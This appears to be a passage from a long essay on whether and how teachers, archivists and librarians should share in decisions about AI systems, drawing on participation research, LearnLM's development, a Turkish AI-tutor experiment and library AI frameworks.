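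How much control this responsibility justifies depends on the decision. It is a good reason to let a teacher withhold a comment or switch the tool off in her own classroom, and to let teachers help decide what a school product is for. It gives them much less of a claim over a general-purpose model that millions of adults use for other things. One could instead argue that the company should be responsible for the pupil's progress, but that would be difficult because the company never meets the pupil and would not notice that he had stopped trying. A teacher who is responsible for a pupil can also be wrong about what will help him, so the argument supports giving teachers a say more strongly than it supports giving them the final decision.

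### Could engineers simply adopt the methods?

Someone could accept that all these methods are good and still leave every decision with engineers. Engineers use statistics without giving statisticians a veto. They could also write a mission statement, log the pages they reject and keep letters in their files without consulting an archivist.

Archival ideas have already influenced AI practice to some extent. Pejathaya (2026), in *New Open-Access Article*, summarises work by Frances Corry, who finds such ideas behind the way AI researchers document their datasets. Corry's example is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which asks dataset makers what they collected and how. Corry also suggests that archives could learn from AI practice. Even Jo and Gebru mainly called for a new specialism within machine learning, with full-time data staff and committees that include domain experts. A company could set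 up all of this and still make every final decision itself.

One reply is that the methods take trained judgement to apply. SAA lists five analyses that go into an appraisal:

- who made the record, and for what purpose
- how significant and sound its information is
- what parallel or related sources exist
- who might use it, and what limits access to it
- whether keeping it is worth the cost

An engineer can quickly turn this list into a form, but to fill it in for the inmates' letters, somebody has to know how many such letters survive elsewhere and whether one inmate who could write was writing for several who could not. If the provenance box contained only "county archive", the form would be nearly useless even with every box filled in.

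Borrowed concepts also lose precision. Desai and colleagues explain *respect des fonds* as keeping material in its original order, which combines two principles that French archivists kept separate. This doesn't weaken their argument, but an engineer who worked from that sentence could keep every letter in sequence and still mix two families' papers. Professionals can misapply the rules as well. In an example from the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry on provenance, archivists followed the rule about keeping a collection together and filed historical photographs under the collectors who had donated them. This obscured the origin the rule was supposed to protect, which was the work of one man, Worcester. The case shows that applying the rule takes judgement, which training does not guarantee.

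Klein and colleagues warn against taking ideas from the humanities without funding or crediting the disciplines that produce them. They ask for humanities scholars to join projects as equal partners from the start, with funding, co-authorship and places in the leadership. Some of this is a defence of university departments, which a software company has no particular reason to fund. Still, archivists' understanding of provenance has changed a great deal since 1841, and a company that copies their current checklist will get later corrections only if someone is still working on them.

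The archivist's trained judgement alone justifies at most a paid advisory role. The case for giving the archivist a share in the decision rests on independence from the product's success. Transcribing the inmates' letters would cost money and delay the launch, and few schools would notice if they were missing. An employee whose bonus depends on the launch has a reason to decide that the letters aren't worth transcribing.

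Jo and Gebru look to professional bodies for this independence. A code of ethics gives archivists grounds to resist an employer who wants to cut corners, and those who breach it can face an ethics panel or lose their membership. This protection is fairly weak because archivists do not generally need a licence to work, so expulsion harms them much less than it would harm a doctor. Jo and Gebru also admit that archives may have no foolproof way to enforce their codes. Working for an employer other than the company probably protects archivists and teachers more than a code does. The county pays its archivist, and the school its teacher, whether or not the essay tool sells. Even this protection weakens if the archive starts to depend on licence fees from the company.

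The case for a shared decision is therefore strongest where no written rule gives the answer and the company stands to gain from one of the options, as with the cost of transcribing the letters. It is weak where a rule is enough, because once someone has decided, for example, that every page must keep its catalogue entry, an engineer can carry that out as well as an archivist, and probably faster.

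## Objections to professional participation: too little power, or the wrong people

If the essay company sets up an advisory panel, ignores most of what its teacher and archivist say, and lists their names on its website, schools may trust the tool more than they would have without the panel. Some critics of participation think this usually happens. Others think the teacher and the archivist should have refused to join. A third group would ask why the company invited them instead of the pupils who use the tool or the families of the people in the records.

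### Approval without power

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the classic complaint about powerless panels. Arnstein had advised the US government on involving residents in the rebuilding of poor city districts, and she ranked such involvement on a ladder of eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win residents round or treat their anger as the problem. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can listen and speak but officials still decide, which Arnstein called tokenism. Residents have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A curator whom an AI company picks for a panel it can overrule is on the fifth rung, placation.

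Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". She also thought it let the powerful claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefited. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to AI and compares it with British colonial rule in the 1920s. Administrators governed through local chiefs and customary rules, which made it look as if local people had a part in colonial rule.

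Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the modern equivalent "participation-washing". They describe cities that require developers to hold public workshops before they can get a permit. Developers can treat the workshop as a formality, ignore residents' recommendations, and still get the permit. Sloane and colleagues add that AI companies already depend on a great deal of work that nobody calls participation. People who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human are labelling images, usually without pay and often without knowing it.

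*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* has the best count of how much participants decide. Delgado and colleagues collected 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. They recorded why each project involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What participants did or could do | Projects, out of 80 |
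|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the project leaders chose the participants. One researcher told the interviewers about recruiting by talking to friends.

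The zero in the last row is partly a result of the method, because a team that participants had persuaded to drop AI would probably not have published a paper on designing an AI system. The other rows may well overstate participants' influence in the field. These researchers chose to describe their work as participatory, and an ordinary software company has less reason to let outsiders influence its objective. The papers all date from 2023 or earlier, so they cover few systems built on today's general-purpose models.

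One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues say it isn't always better. A short session can take people's knowledge and give them nothing in return, or use up the goodwill and budget that a more serious process would need.

Still, people with very little power have sometimes prevented harm. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026) recall in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* that around 2000, people who asked a search engine whether the Holocaust happened tended to get sites that denied it. Neither the search engines' developers nor the people running reputable Holocaust sites had expected the question. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online reference material and worked with Google to make its own site more prominent in the results. The museum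 had no veto over Google's rankings, and Google could have ignored it.

One of the two people who tell this story works for the museum, and neither gives figures for how much the results improved. Google also had little to lose by taking the advice, since nobody had chosen to promote those sites. The example is good evidence that advice can fix an oversight, but little evidence of whether a company would take advice that would reduce its sales.

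### Experts who become data collectors

Developers can give professionals a lot of work while using little of their expertise. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI systems for low-resource settings, who worked with domain experts including farmers and radiologists. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, developers tended to blame the experts for being lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them.

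The same could happen to a teacher who rates the essay tool's comments from one to five. She gives an accurate comment a two because it tells the pupil the answer, while the other raters give it a five. The scale doesn't let her explain why, so the engineer records her professional judgment as noise and sends her a reminder of the guidelines.

Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed only developers, so their study is better evidence of how developers see experts than of how well the experts worked. The pattern does not seem to be limited to poorer regions. *What Makes An Expert?*, a review of 112 machine-learning publications that mention experts or expertise, found that researchers often left the word "expert" undefined and tended to use experts for tasks such as labelling data. The researchers rarely looked for knowledge that comes without a degree or certificate.

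Some professionals also fear that they are training their replacements. In *The Paradox of Professional Input*, Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) argue that experts who put their unspoken knowledge into words for an AI system may speed up the automation of their own work. The paper does not measure this effect. For example, a teacher may have spent years learning exactly when to ask a question instead of giving an answer, and a company may pay her by the hour to explain it.

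Deskilling can also happen after launch, when people lose practice at a task that a machine now does for them. Communications of the ACM reports a medical case in which the rate of detecting precancerous lesions without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If teachers similarly lost practice at marking drafts, they would also become worse at noticing the tool's mistakes.

Research summarised by the journal Big Data & Society (2026) links these problems under the term "AI Failure Loops". Developers overrate what AI can do and underrate what workers do, especially in jobs that society undervalues because mostly women do them. In many countries, these jobs include teaching and librarianship. The resulting AI systems make the workers' skill even harder to see. The proposed remedy is to give workers a central part in designing, evaluating and governing AI systems. This supports more participation, provided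 that it goes well beyond labelling.

### Refusing to take part

Some librarians, archivists and teachers draw the opposite conclusion and decline to participate. Violet Fox, a librarian whose definition Lee and colleagues adopt, describes AI refusal as a spectrum. At one end, people refuse to use AI tools at all. Others use them as little as possible, or refuse only to accept that AI is inevitable. Teachers of writing have their own version of refusal, which Sano-Franchini, McIntyre and Fernandes also describe as taking many forms in *Refusing generative AI in writing studies* (2024), cited in a library guide from Olympic College.

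The practical reason for refusing is that these professionals weren't consulted early enough to affect the decision. In a toolkit for "AI skeptics and refusers" in libraries, the Library Freedom Project (2026) objects that educational technology companies add AI to products that libraries and schools already have, with little or no warning, and that supporters of AI hold most of the institutional power over licensed software. A librarian in that position may be invited to a workshop on using the new feature well, where she can't discuss whether the library should have it. If she attends, her manager can report that staff were consulted.

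A more basic objection is that archival records should not be turned into data at all. Since the 2010s, a movement called "collections as data" has encouraged libraries, archives and museums to release digitised holdings in forms that computers can process in bulk. Michelle Caswell, an archival scholar, contributed a statement called "Against Archival Collections as Data" to an April 2023 meeting of the movement, which also produced del Rio Riande's *Future directions* (2023). Better filters or fuller catalogue entries would not satisfy an archivist who takes Caswell's title literally, and helping to clean the dataset would mean accepting the practice they oppose.

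Most of the movement took a more moderate position. Its 2023 Vancouver Statement accepted that collections might become training data, and asked the people who look after them to set up safeguards against misuse and loss of context.

Lee, who wrote the white paper's chapter on refusal, wants to use refusal to sort good uses of AI from bad ones. Lee's grandmother survived Auschwitz, and Lee has long been uneasy about efforts to reanimate survivors with AI. Other contributors to the white paper object to image generators that show survivors as imagined children, and to chatbots that pose as victims such as Anne Frank. But Lee also traced family history through digitised archives, which people can search only because software has recognised the text on millions of scanned pages. Lee thinks the question for such tools is how to use them responsibly, and is still optimistic that AI could help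 people navigate hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded testimony.

The usual reply to refusal is that somebody less careful will make the decision instead. A participant in a town hall held by the American Library Association (2026) wrote in the chat of being torn between wanting to help shape AI, since it was happening anyway, and worrying about its environmental impact. Gray (2026), a university librarian who identifies as deeply anti-AI, makes the same reply in *Refusing (to let go of) AI*. Gray doubts that refusal will persuade many colleagues, and worries that it makes people think they must choose between rejecting AI outright and adopting it uncritically. In classes, Gray has students put the same prompt to several AI tools and compare the answers, or connect anthropologists' rules about informants with questions about who owns training data. Gray's evidence is teaching experience,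 and nobody in the exchange has measured whether refusal or engagement changes more minds.

Refusers would answer that they are still participating. *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs* (McElroy, 2026) builds on the idea that media education should include chances to resist particular technologies and reshape them. Birhane and colleagues also count deliberate abstention as participation.

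The effect of a refusal depends on what the refuser controls. A developer will not notice if one librarian stops using its chatbot. But if a county archive withholds inmates' letters that exist nowhere else, a company that wants them has to negotiate or do without. Māori speakers had this kind of leverage when they withheld their recordings of their language from companies, and teachers gain some when they refuse together through a union. An archive has much less leverage over pages that are already online, because a developer may have copied them years ago.

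The public also loses something when institutions withhold material. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) objects to a University of Virginia protocol that would deny AI developers access unless the institution kept real control of its material, arguing that control is the wrong framework for libraries. A history teacher who wants her class to read the inmates' letters might agree. Refusal therefore makes most sense when a professional objects to the tool's purpose or is using the refusal to get better terms. An archivist who only expects the tool to contain mistakes would do more good by reporting them.

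### Professionals are not the people most affected

The objections so far concern what professionals can achieve. One can also ask what entitles them to participate. The pupils wrote the work that the tool comments on, and the inmates are the people the records describe, whereas the teacher and the archivist are involved through their jobs.

Archivists differ from the people in their records in ways that matter to their role in designing and reviewing AI systems. *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which 97.7% of the United Kingdom's archives workforce identified as White, compared with 87.5% of all workers. In a 2017 survey of about 2,200 American archivists, 87.7% were White. Colonial officials created many European archives to run an empire, and later cataloguers often described colonised people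 in the officials' vocabulary.

A mostly White workforce can still catalogue colonial records fairly, but archivists disagree about what fairness requires. T. R. Schellenberg's *Modern Archives* (1956), which is still influential, has no role for the archivist's own point of view. Caswell thinks this supposedly neutral position is really the unstated perspective of a White man, and wants archivists to work from the perspective of marginalised people. Jessica Tai asks archivists to disclose their own backgrounds. A company that invites an archivist therefore gets one side of this disagreement and may not realise there is another.

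Jaillant and colleagues interviewed ten women and ten men in May and June 2024, among them archivists, curators and academics, mostly at large institutions in Europe and the United States. They found little collaboration between the people who make AI and the people who look after collections, and concluded that bringing the two together was essential for making archives more diverse. They acknowledged that their interviewees were mostly White and that few came from the Global South. The study is therefore useful evidence of what professionals think about diversity, but not of whether the communities in colonial records would be content to have those professionals speak for them.

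Rolan and Lewis (2024), in *The perpetual twilight of records*, would give the decision to the people whom records describe. They work at a laboratory in Australia that develops technology to prevent the exploitation of children, and they think such technology should not itself rest on exploitative data. They argue that a record about a person can be part of that person, and that silence is not consent to a new use. By their standard, consent to the use of records has to meet five conditions:

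- nobody has put pressure on the person
- the person agrees before the use begins
- the person understands what the use is, and can ask questions
- the agreement covers a specific purpose
- the person can take it back later

They call this approach *consentful* because it treats consent as ongoing and changeable, and they describe a system their laboratory has developed to manage it. In the case of the 1958 children's home report that a privacy filter might miss, an archivist could judge, perhaps correctly, that the report is historically valuable and that few readers would recognise the family. Neither judgement amounts to permission from the child, who may now be a pensioner.

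Rolan and Lewis acknowledge that some people do not know a record of them exists, and that hearing about it may revive old pain. Others want nothing to do with an institution that harmed them. It is also hard to see how anyone could obtain such consent for the trillion words used to train a general-purpose model, or from workhouse inmates who died in the nineteenth century. The method suits modest-sized collections about living people.

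### When a professional can speak for someone else

Designers often let professionals stand in for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found a project in which educators played the part of children to help design how a robot should behave. In another project, an interviewee said, children had a stake but no legal capacity to make decisions. Delgado and colleagues are wary of such stand-ins. A teacher may be a poor guide to what other teachers want, and is probably a worse one to what a thirteen-year-old thinks.

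The defence of letting professionals stand in for the people affected is that representing others is part of their job. Archivists have duties to the people in their records, and teachers have to consider pupils who would never volunteer for a panel. A panel of pupils might also choose the tool that finishes homework fastest.

Inviting affected people directly also has a selection problem. Birhane and colleagues note that the worst-off are usually left out because they lack the time, literacy or contacts to take part. They add that calling a group a "community" can hide differences of power within it. For example, descendants who answer a company's advertisement may have little in common with those who never see it.

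Professional expertise qualifies people to make some decisions but not others. The teacher is the right person to judge whether a comment will teach a pupil anything, though she should check her judgment against what pupils do. She can also say which of the pupils' old essays would make good examples, but the pupils wrote them, and her expertise doesn't entitle her to let the company train on them. Similarly, an archivist can explain what a letter means and why it matters, but isn't thereby entitled to consent for the family.

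Some questions are too large for either group to settle. Birhane and colleagues argue that panels convened by private companies cannot replace democratic government on matters of major public concern. Whether schools may use AI to decide which pupils get extra help is probably one of these matters, even if teachers sit on the company's panel.

### A test of substantive participation

Birhane and colleagues end with 17 questions for anyone planning a participatory project, such as whether participants can question if the product should exist and whether the team could collect its data again in response to participants' feedback. Sloane and colleagues ask for consent, pay and long-term commitment. These points and the failures that Delgado and colleagues counted can be reduced to six conditions that an archivist or teacher could check before accepting an invitation.

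| Condition | What to ask | A failing answer from the essay company |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Can we still change the purpose or the data, or stop the project? | "We launch next month" |
| Information | Will we see the data sources, the instructions and the test results? | "We'll give you a demonstration" |
| Pay | Who pays for our time, and does the money depend on what we conclude? | "It would look good on your CV" |
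| Authority | Which decisions can we make or block? | "We really value your input" |
| Dissent | May we publish our disagreement? | "The confidentiality agreement covers everything" |
| Response | Must you answer our recommendations in writing, with reasons? | "We'll pass them on to the team" |

Timing and information come first, because someone who joins after the system has been trained, or who sees only a demonstration, has little to contribute. Participation is binding only if it comes with authority, which most invitations will not include. But an archivist who turned down every advisory role would have turned down the museum's work with Google.

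When professionals lack authority over a decision, the right to dissent publicly and the company's duty to respond do the most to meet Arnstein's complaint. If the archivist may write publicly that she advised against launching without the inmates' letters, the essay company can't use her name as a sign of approval. A duty to respond addresses the problem of the empty planning workshop, because the company has to read a recommendation before it can give its reasons for rejecting it.

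These conditions can conflict. A company will show less to someone who may publish, so the two sides might agree that the archivist can publish her conclusions but not the company's code or its pupils' essays. Without pay, only people who can afford to work for nothing will take part, but pay from the company gives participants a reason to be agreeable. Fixing the fee in advance, or having the archive pay for the archivist's time, reduces that problem.

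No published study appears to have tested whether projects that meet these conditions produce better systems. Birhane and colleagues warn that many benefits of participation, such as people's sense of their own power, are slow to appear and hard to measure. The test can therefore identify sham participation, but passing it doesn't guarantee a good system.

It also doesn't cover what happens to the work afterwards. Birhane and colleagues studied Masakhane, a machine translation project for African languages with more than 400 participants from over 20 countries. Participants voted on meeting agendas, had a say at every stage and could raise objections, so the project would do well on timing and authority. The project produced tests for translating English into 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues point out that companies with far more computing power can now use the results to improve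 their own products without giving anything back to the speakers. To prevent that, the participants would have needed rights over the data as well as a say in the project.

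## Setting objectives: what changes when educators and librarians take part

If the essay company accepts the teacher's view that pupils should learn to write better essays without the tool, engineers still have to turn that goal into examples, ratings and tests before they can train a model on it. The goal's meaning can shift at each step.

### From "do not give the answer away" to a training signal

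Google has published an unusually full account of this process for LearnLM, its project to make Gemini models better at teaching. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, describe the first version, LearnLM-Tutor. They began with UK workshops for 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mainly high-school teachers of science and mathematics. They also interviewed six teachers and academics, and worked closely with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube.

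Much of the advice overlapped. The educators in the interviews didn't want a tutor to give away solutions too early, and Shiffman wanted it to help learners discover their own answers. Three adults on an online programming course also didn't want the tutor to give too much away, because they felt proud of doing things themselves. The table shows this principle in the two versions of LearnLM that Google described in 2024.

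| Step | Form the principle took | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Do not give away solutions prematurely | Agreement, since teachers differ on what is premature |
| Rubric | Raters score whether the tutor gives away answers "too quickly" | The teacher's reason for waiting |
| Example dialogues | Teachers and researchers write model conversations with invented learners | Pupils who behave differently from the invented ones |
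| Automatic test | A second AI model scores replies under the heading "Do not reveal the answer" | The timing |
| Rated outputs | Raters label how well each reply follows a written teaching instruction | Whether the instruction was good teaching |
| Training signal | A reward model learns to predict the labels, and training favours replies it scores highly | Whatever the raters noticed but could not record |

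To a teacher, "prematurely" is the important word, and it is also the hardest to preserve. A rater reading a transcript can see that the tutor gave the answer in its third message, but often can't tell whether the pupil was about to work it out or give up. Jurenka and colleagues developed their rubric, the list of qualities that raters score, with teachers as advisers, and they kept timing in it. The name of the matching automatic test leaves out timing, although the AI model that does the scoring works from longer instructions than the name.

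To collect example dialogues, the team first paid human tutors and learners to chat by text. The conversations were uneven and included remarks such as "looks like our time is up", so they were of limited use. The team then worked with teachers on a small number of "golden conversations", each based on a lesson, a short description of a learner and a list of behaviours to include. Because this was slow, the writers used AI to draft some passages and then edited them. Most of the other dialogues came from AI models that played both tutor and learner, or from mathematics problems converted into conversations.

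The golden conversations mainly helped with style, such as when to pause and how to encourage a learner. The more synthetic dialogues filled gaps in substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake. Teachers therefore seem to have influenced the tutor's manner more than its handling of errors, which is odd since diagnosing errors is much of their job.

The principle then turned out to be too strong. Early versions asked learners unnecessary questions, which slowed and frustrated them. After this feedback, the team steered the model away from withholding answers. The final version scored worse than earlier ones on avoiding giving answers away too quickly, but much better on asking questions appropriately. The correction was probably sensible. Educators had supplied the principle, but Google's team decided how far to relax it.

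Two things educators ask for can also conflict. Educators had complained about long, dense replies, so the team made LearnLM-Tutor's messages about 30% shorter than those of the ordinary Gemini model. Teachers then rated the tutor slightly lower for speaking encouragingly, which educators had also asked for. The difference was not statistically significant, and Jurenka and colleagues suggest the shorter messages as only one possible cause.

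### Whose idea of good teaching?

*LearnLM* (2024), a follow-up report by Google's LearnLM team, describes input from schools, educational technology companies, non-profits and government agencies, including more than 20 interviews. The team concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every age, subject and culture. By December 2024, it had changed its objective from training the model towards a single style of teaching to training it to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes.

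Each training conversation now began with its own instruction, such as offering hints or keeping to the topic. Raters labelled replies by how well they followed it, and those labels were used to train the reward model. The team found this considerably more effective than using example dialogues alone, because the labels could capture subtle differences in how a tutor followed an instruction over a long conversation.

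This partly answers the complaint that a few dozen British teachers should not settle how the world's children learn, because it gives more control to whoever writes the instructions. For the essay tool, that could be the teacher, if the company lets her. But a model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. If she writes "never reveal the answer", the boy who has tried twice and is about to give up may get a third hint instead of the answer.

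Researchers know little about how well tutors help a student who stays stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports no earlier study of whether a tutor with such restrictions adapts its help in that situation. Mathematics may also be the easy case. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report on a trial of LearnLM in UK classrooms, notes that mathematics problems often have verifiable solutions. In history, it is less obvious what the answer is. Telling a pupil that officials wrote the workhouse report might give away the whole exercise, or it might be the fact he needs to begin.

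A release test can also fail to uphold the principle if its conversations are too short. *SafeTutors* (2026) tested eleven models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The average rate of "pedagogical harm", its category for bad teaching, rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer conversations. Ten of the eleven were open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. Still, a company that checks only a tutor's first reply could release one that teaches badly later in the conversation.

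### Teachers' verdicts on the result

Google tested the second version on 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a type of learner. Fewer than 200 educators and experienced tutors played the learners, and a separate group of more than 200 compared the transcripts, producing 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations. On average, the second group preferred LearnLM by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages measure how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM, not how often they preferred it.

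The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because Google made LearnLM by adding teaching data to that model, so it isolates the effect of the added data fairly well. But Google did not train a third model on teaching data devised by engineers alone, so the comparison can't show how much of that effect came from educators. The experts also judged the models on qualities that Google was trying to improve.

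The people who played learners judged the models differently from those who assessed the conversations, and had no substantial preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The same split appeared in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), in which 189 educators played learners and 206 experts judged the conversations without knowing which model was which. The experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups, excluding ties, while the educators ranked it level with ChatGPT-4o for helping them reach their goals. One educator wrote that "a lazy student" would have loved ChatGPT-4o, but that as a tutor it was "not good at all".

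This is good evidence that professionals would set a different objective from the one users' ratings imply, so a company that trained its tutor on teachers' judgements would get a different product from one that trained it on pupils' thumbs-up votes. But teachers' judgements can also be wrong. One participant in the 2024 study complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers even when the student clearly needed them. *LearnLM* says it is unclear how well high scores on its rubric translate into learning.

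Jurenka and colleagues tested the first version with students in an introductory programming course at Arizona State University. Of the 113 who signed up, 74 used it, and the team interviewed ten of the active users. Nine preferred it to the other help available, mostly because it replied instantly. Three were not confident they could keep learning to code without it. The essay teacher would worry about those three, who might count as successes in a satisfaction survey.

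### Practice marks and exam marks

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured what students could do after losing access to the AI. They ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam with closely matching problems, without books or laptops.

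The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three forms of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, with instructions to act as a tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4. Its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them, and a rule to give hints but not the answer.

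| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The score for each AI group is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those who had only textbooks.

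The essay company's engineer wanted to raise marks on a pupil's second draft, which the pupil writes with the tool's help. Judged by how well students did while using them, both chatbots also succeeded. But students who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam, and GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam results. The GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

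The experiment does not support crediting teachers with the whole difference between the two chatbots, because GPT Tutor combined the solutions, the teachers' notes and the hints rule, and no group received only one of them. The solutions alone may explain much of the higher practice score with GPT Tutor, because GPT Base answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so supplying the solutions would probably help less now.

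The hints rule is the more likely reason that GPT Tutor did no harm. Students' most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, and the researchers concluded that relying on it this way harmed students more than its mistakes did. An engineer could have written a hints rule without consulting anyone. Researchers could test what the teachers' notes added by giving two groups the same rule and solutions, but including the notes for only one group.

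Teachers also contributed outside the chatbot, writing the practice problems and designing the marking scheme. One of the researchers, Özge Kabakcı, is a mathematics teacher, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The others include professors of business and computer science, so people don't have to be teachers to think of testing students without the tool.

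In the Turkish study, careful design only avoided harm, but other AI tutors have improved learning. The 2026 study of guided tutors cites a university physics course in which students learned more from a researcher-designed tutor than from active-learning classes.

### Lumilo, an older classroom tool

Some years before chatbots reached schools, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University designed a tool with mathematics teachers whose classes used an earlier kind of tutoring software. They asked the teachers what superpowers they would like in class. One popular wish was to see what pupils were thinking. The result was Lumilo, mixed-reality glasses that display symbols above pupils' heads so the teacher can see, for instance, who is stuck or misusing the software.

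Developers of tutoring software normally try to improve the software's replies, but with Lumilo the objective changed to directing the teacher to pupils whom the software was not helping. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven reported an experiment with 286 pupils, 18 classes and eight teachers in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (2018). Some teachers had the full glasses, some had a version without the advanced analysis of pupils' work, and some had no glasses. Pupils learned most with the full version, which also narrowed the gap between pupils who started with different levels of knowledge.

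The simpler glasses make this a stronger design than a plain before-and-after test because they rule out the headset's novelty as the explanation. The experiment shows that the information helped pupils, but not that co-design produced better information than engineers would have chosen, because nobody built an engineers' version for comparison.

### How libraries set requirements

A library deciding whether to use AI has an advantage over the essay teacher because it usually controls the purpose of its project. But it is hard to state that purpose before the choice of a vendor's product determines it. The Library of Congress framework, which includes the vendor form described earlier, divides the work into three phases: understand, experiment and implement. In each phase, staff consider the data, the models and the people involved.

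During the first phase, staff fill in worksheets on the risks of a proposed use, the state of the data, and what would count as success. They then test particular models on library material with users, and set quality baselines from the results. If a library wants AI to draft catalogue records, for example, an engineer might report one accuracy figure for the whole record, while a cataloguer could require near-perfect accuracy in authors' names and accept more errors in subject headings, which a colleague will check anyway.

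The framework's definition of "people" covers a system's designers and users, anyone the system affects, and anyone who appears in the data. The version presented to a United Nations audience in *Exploring Computational Description* (Saccucci and Potter, 2024) also includes whoever is responsible for the AI's outputs. As of late 2024, the library had not completed the implementation phase of any project, so the framework offers a method for setting objectives but no evidence yet that readers get a better service.

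Viewfinder, a toolkit for discussing values, is used earlier, when staff may not have agreed on what they want. Librarians and technology ethicists at four American universities developed it from research done between 2022 and 2025. Montana State University Library's *Responsible AI in Libraries and Archives* explains that it began as a deck of cards and later became a website. The toolkit was created partly because a literature review by the same project found that only a third of publications on library and archive AI projects discussed ethical issues beyond accuracy and keeping a human involved.

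In an exercise on Montana State University Library's *Viewfinder* site, participants choose an AI project, real or imagined, and pick the three values that matter most to them. They then pick values for somebody in a different position, such as a student, a researcher, a library administrator or a vendor. Finally, participants discuss where the two lists agree, who would be accountable and what biases they may have brought.

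Montana State published four case studies in September 2026. *Organizational values inventory* (Finnell, 2026) describes how staff at Colgate University Libraries applied the exercise to a possible library chatbot. Nearly everyone chose trust as a top value, and many insisted that the chatbot should still let students deal with real people. Staff also wanted to build some friction into research so that AI would not let students skip the learning. This is the librarians' version of not giving the answer away, and it would have to pass through the same steps to affect a product. A vendor that measures how quickly its chatbot resolves questions would probably record the friction as a fault.

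The session produced an inventory of shared values, but no specification for a chatbot or decision on whether to have one. Staff did not settle whether job security and accessibility belonged on Viewfinder's list, or which AI project to use for a wider staff exercise. Finnell considers the exercise a way to start a conversation and recommends holding it before people become set in their views. Colgate also made sure that no head of department led a group containing their own staff, which seems wise when one of the topics is whether people will lose their jobs to AI.

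Colgate's staff found it hard to choose values for other people and felt they were making assumptions. Finnell regards this discomfort as productive, and it may well be. But librarians who imagine what a student values are still guessing, and inviting some students would have let the group check its guesses.

In *Viewfinder Case Study*, McKelvey (2026) used the exercise at Montana State to consider the AI search tools, summaries and chatbots that vendors are adding to products libraries already license. One outcome was a set of questions, based on values such as privacy, transparency and cost, that libraries can use to assess these features. The questions are closer to a requirement than a general commitment to trust is, because a library can put the same ones to every vendor and compare the answers. Whether a vendor changes anything in response depends on the library's power to refuse the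 feature.

### Specifications for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models write documents describing how a model should behave and use them in training. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Both companies have asked outsiders for their views, but mostly members of the public rather than of any particular profession.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which roughly 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The researchers removed duplicates and reworded the public's statements to suit the training method, then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests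 of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

The two models differed mainly in their constitutions, so this comparison comes closer to isolating outsiders' contribution than anything Google or Bastani and colleagues did for teachers. But the public's model remained an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to keep. In 2024, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

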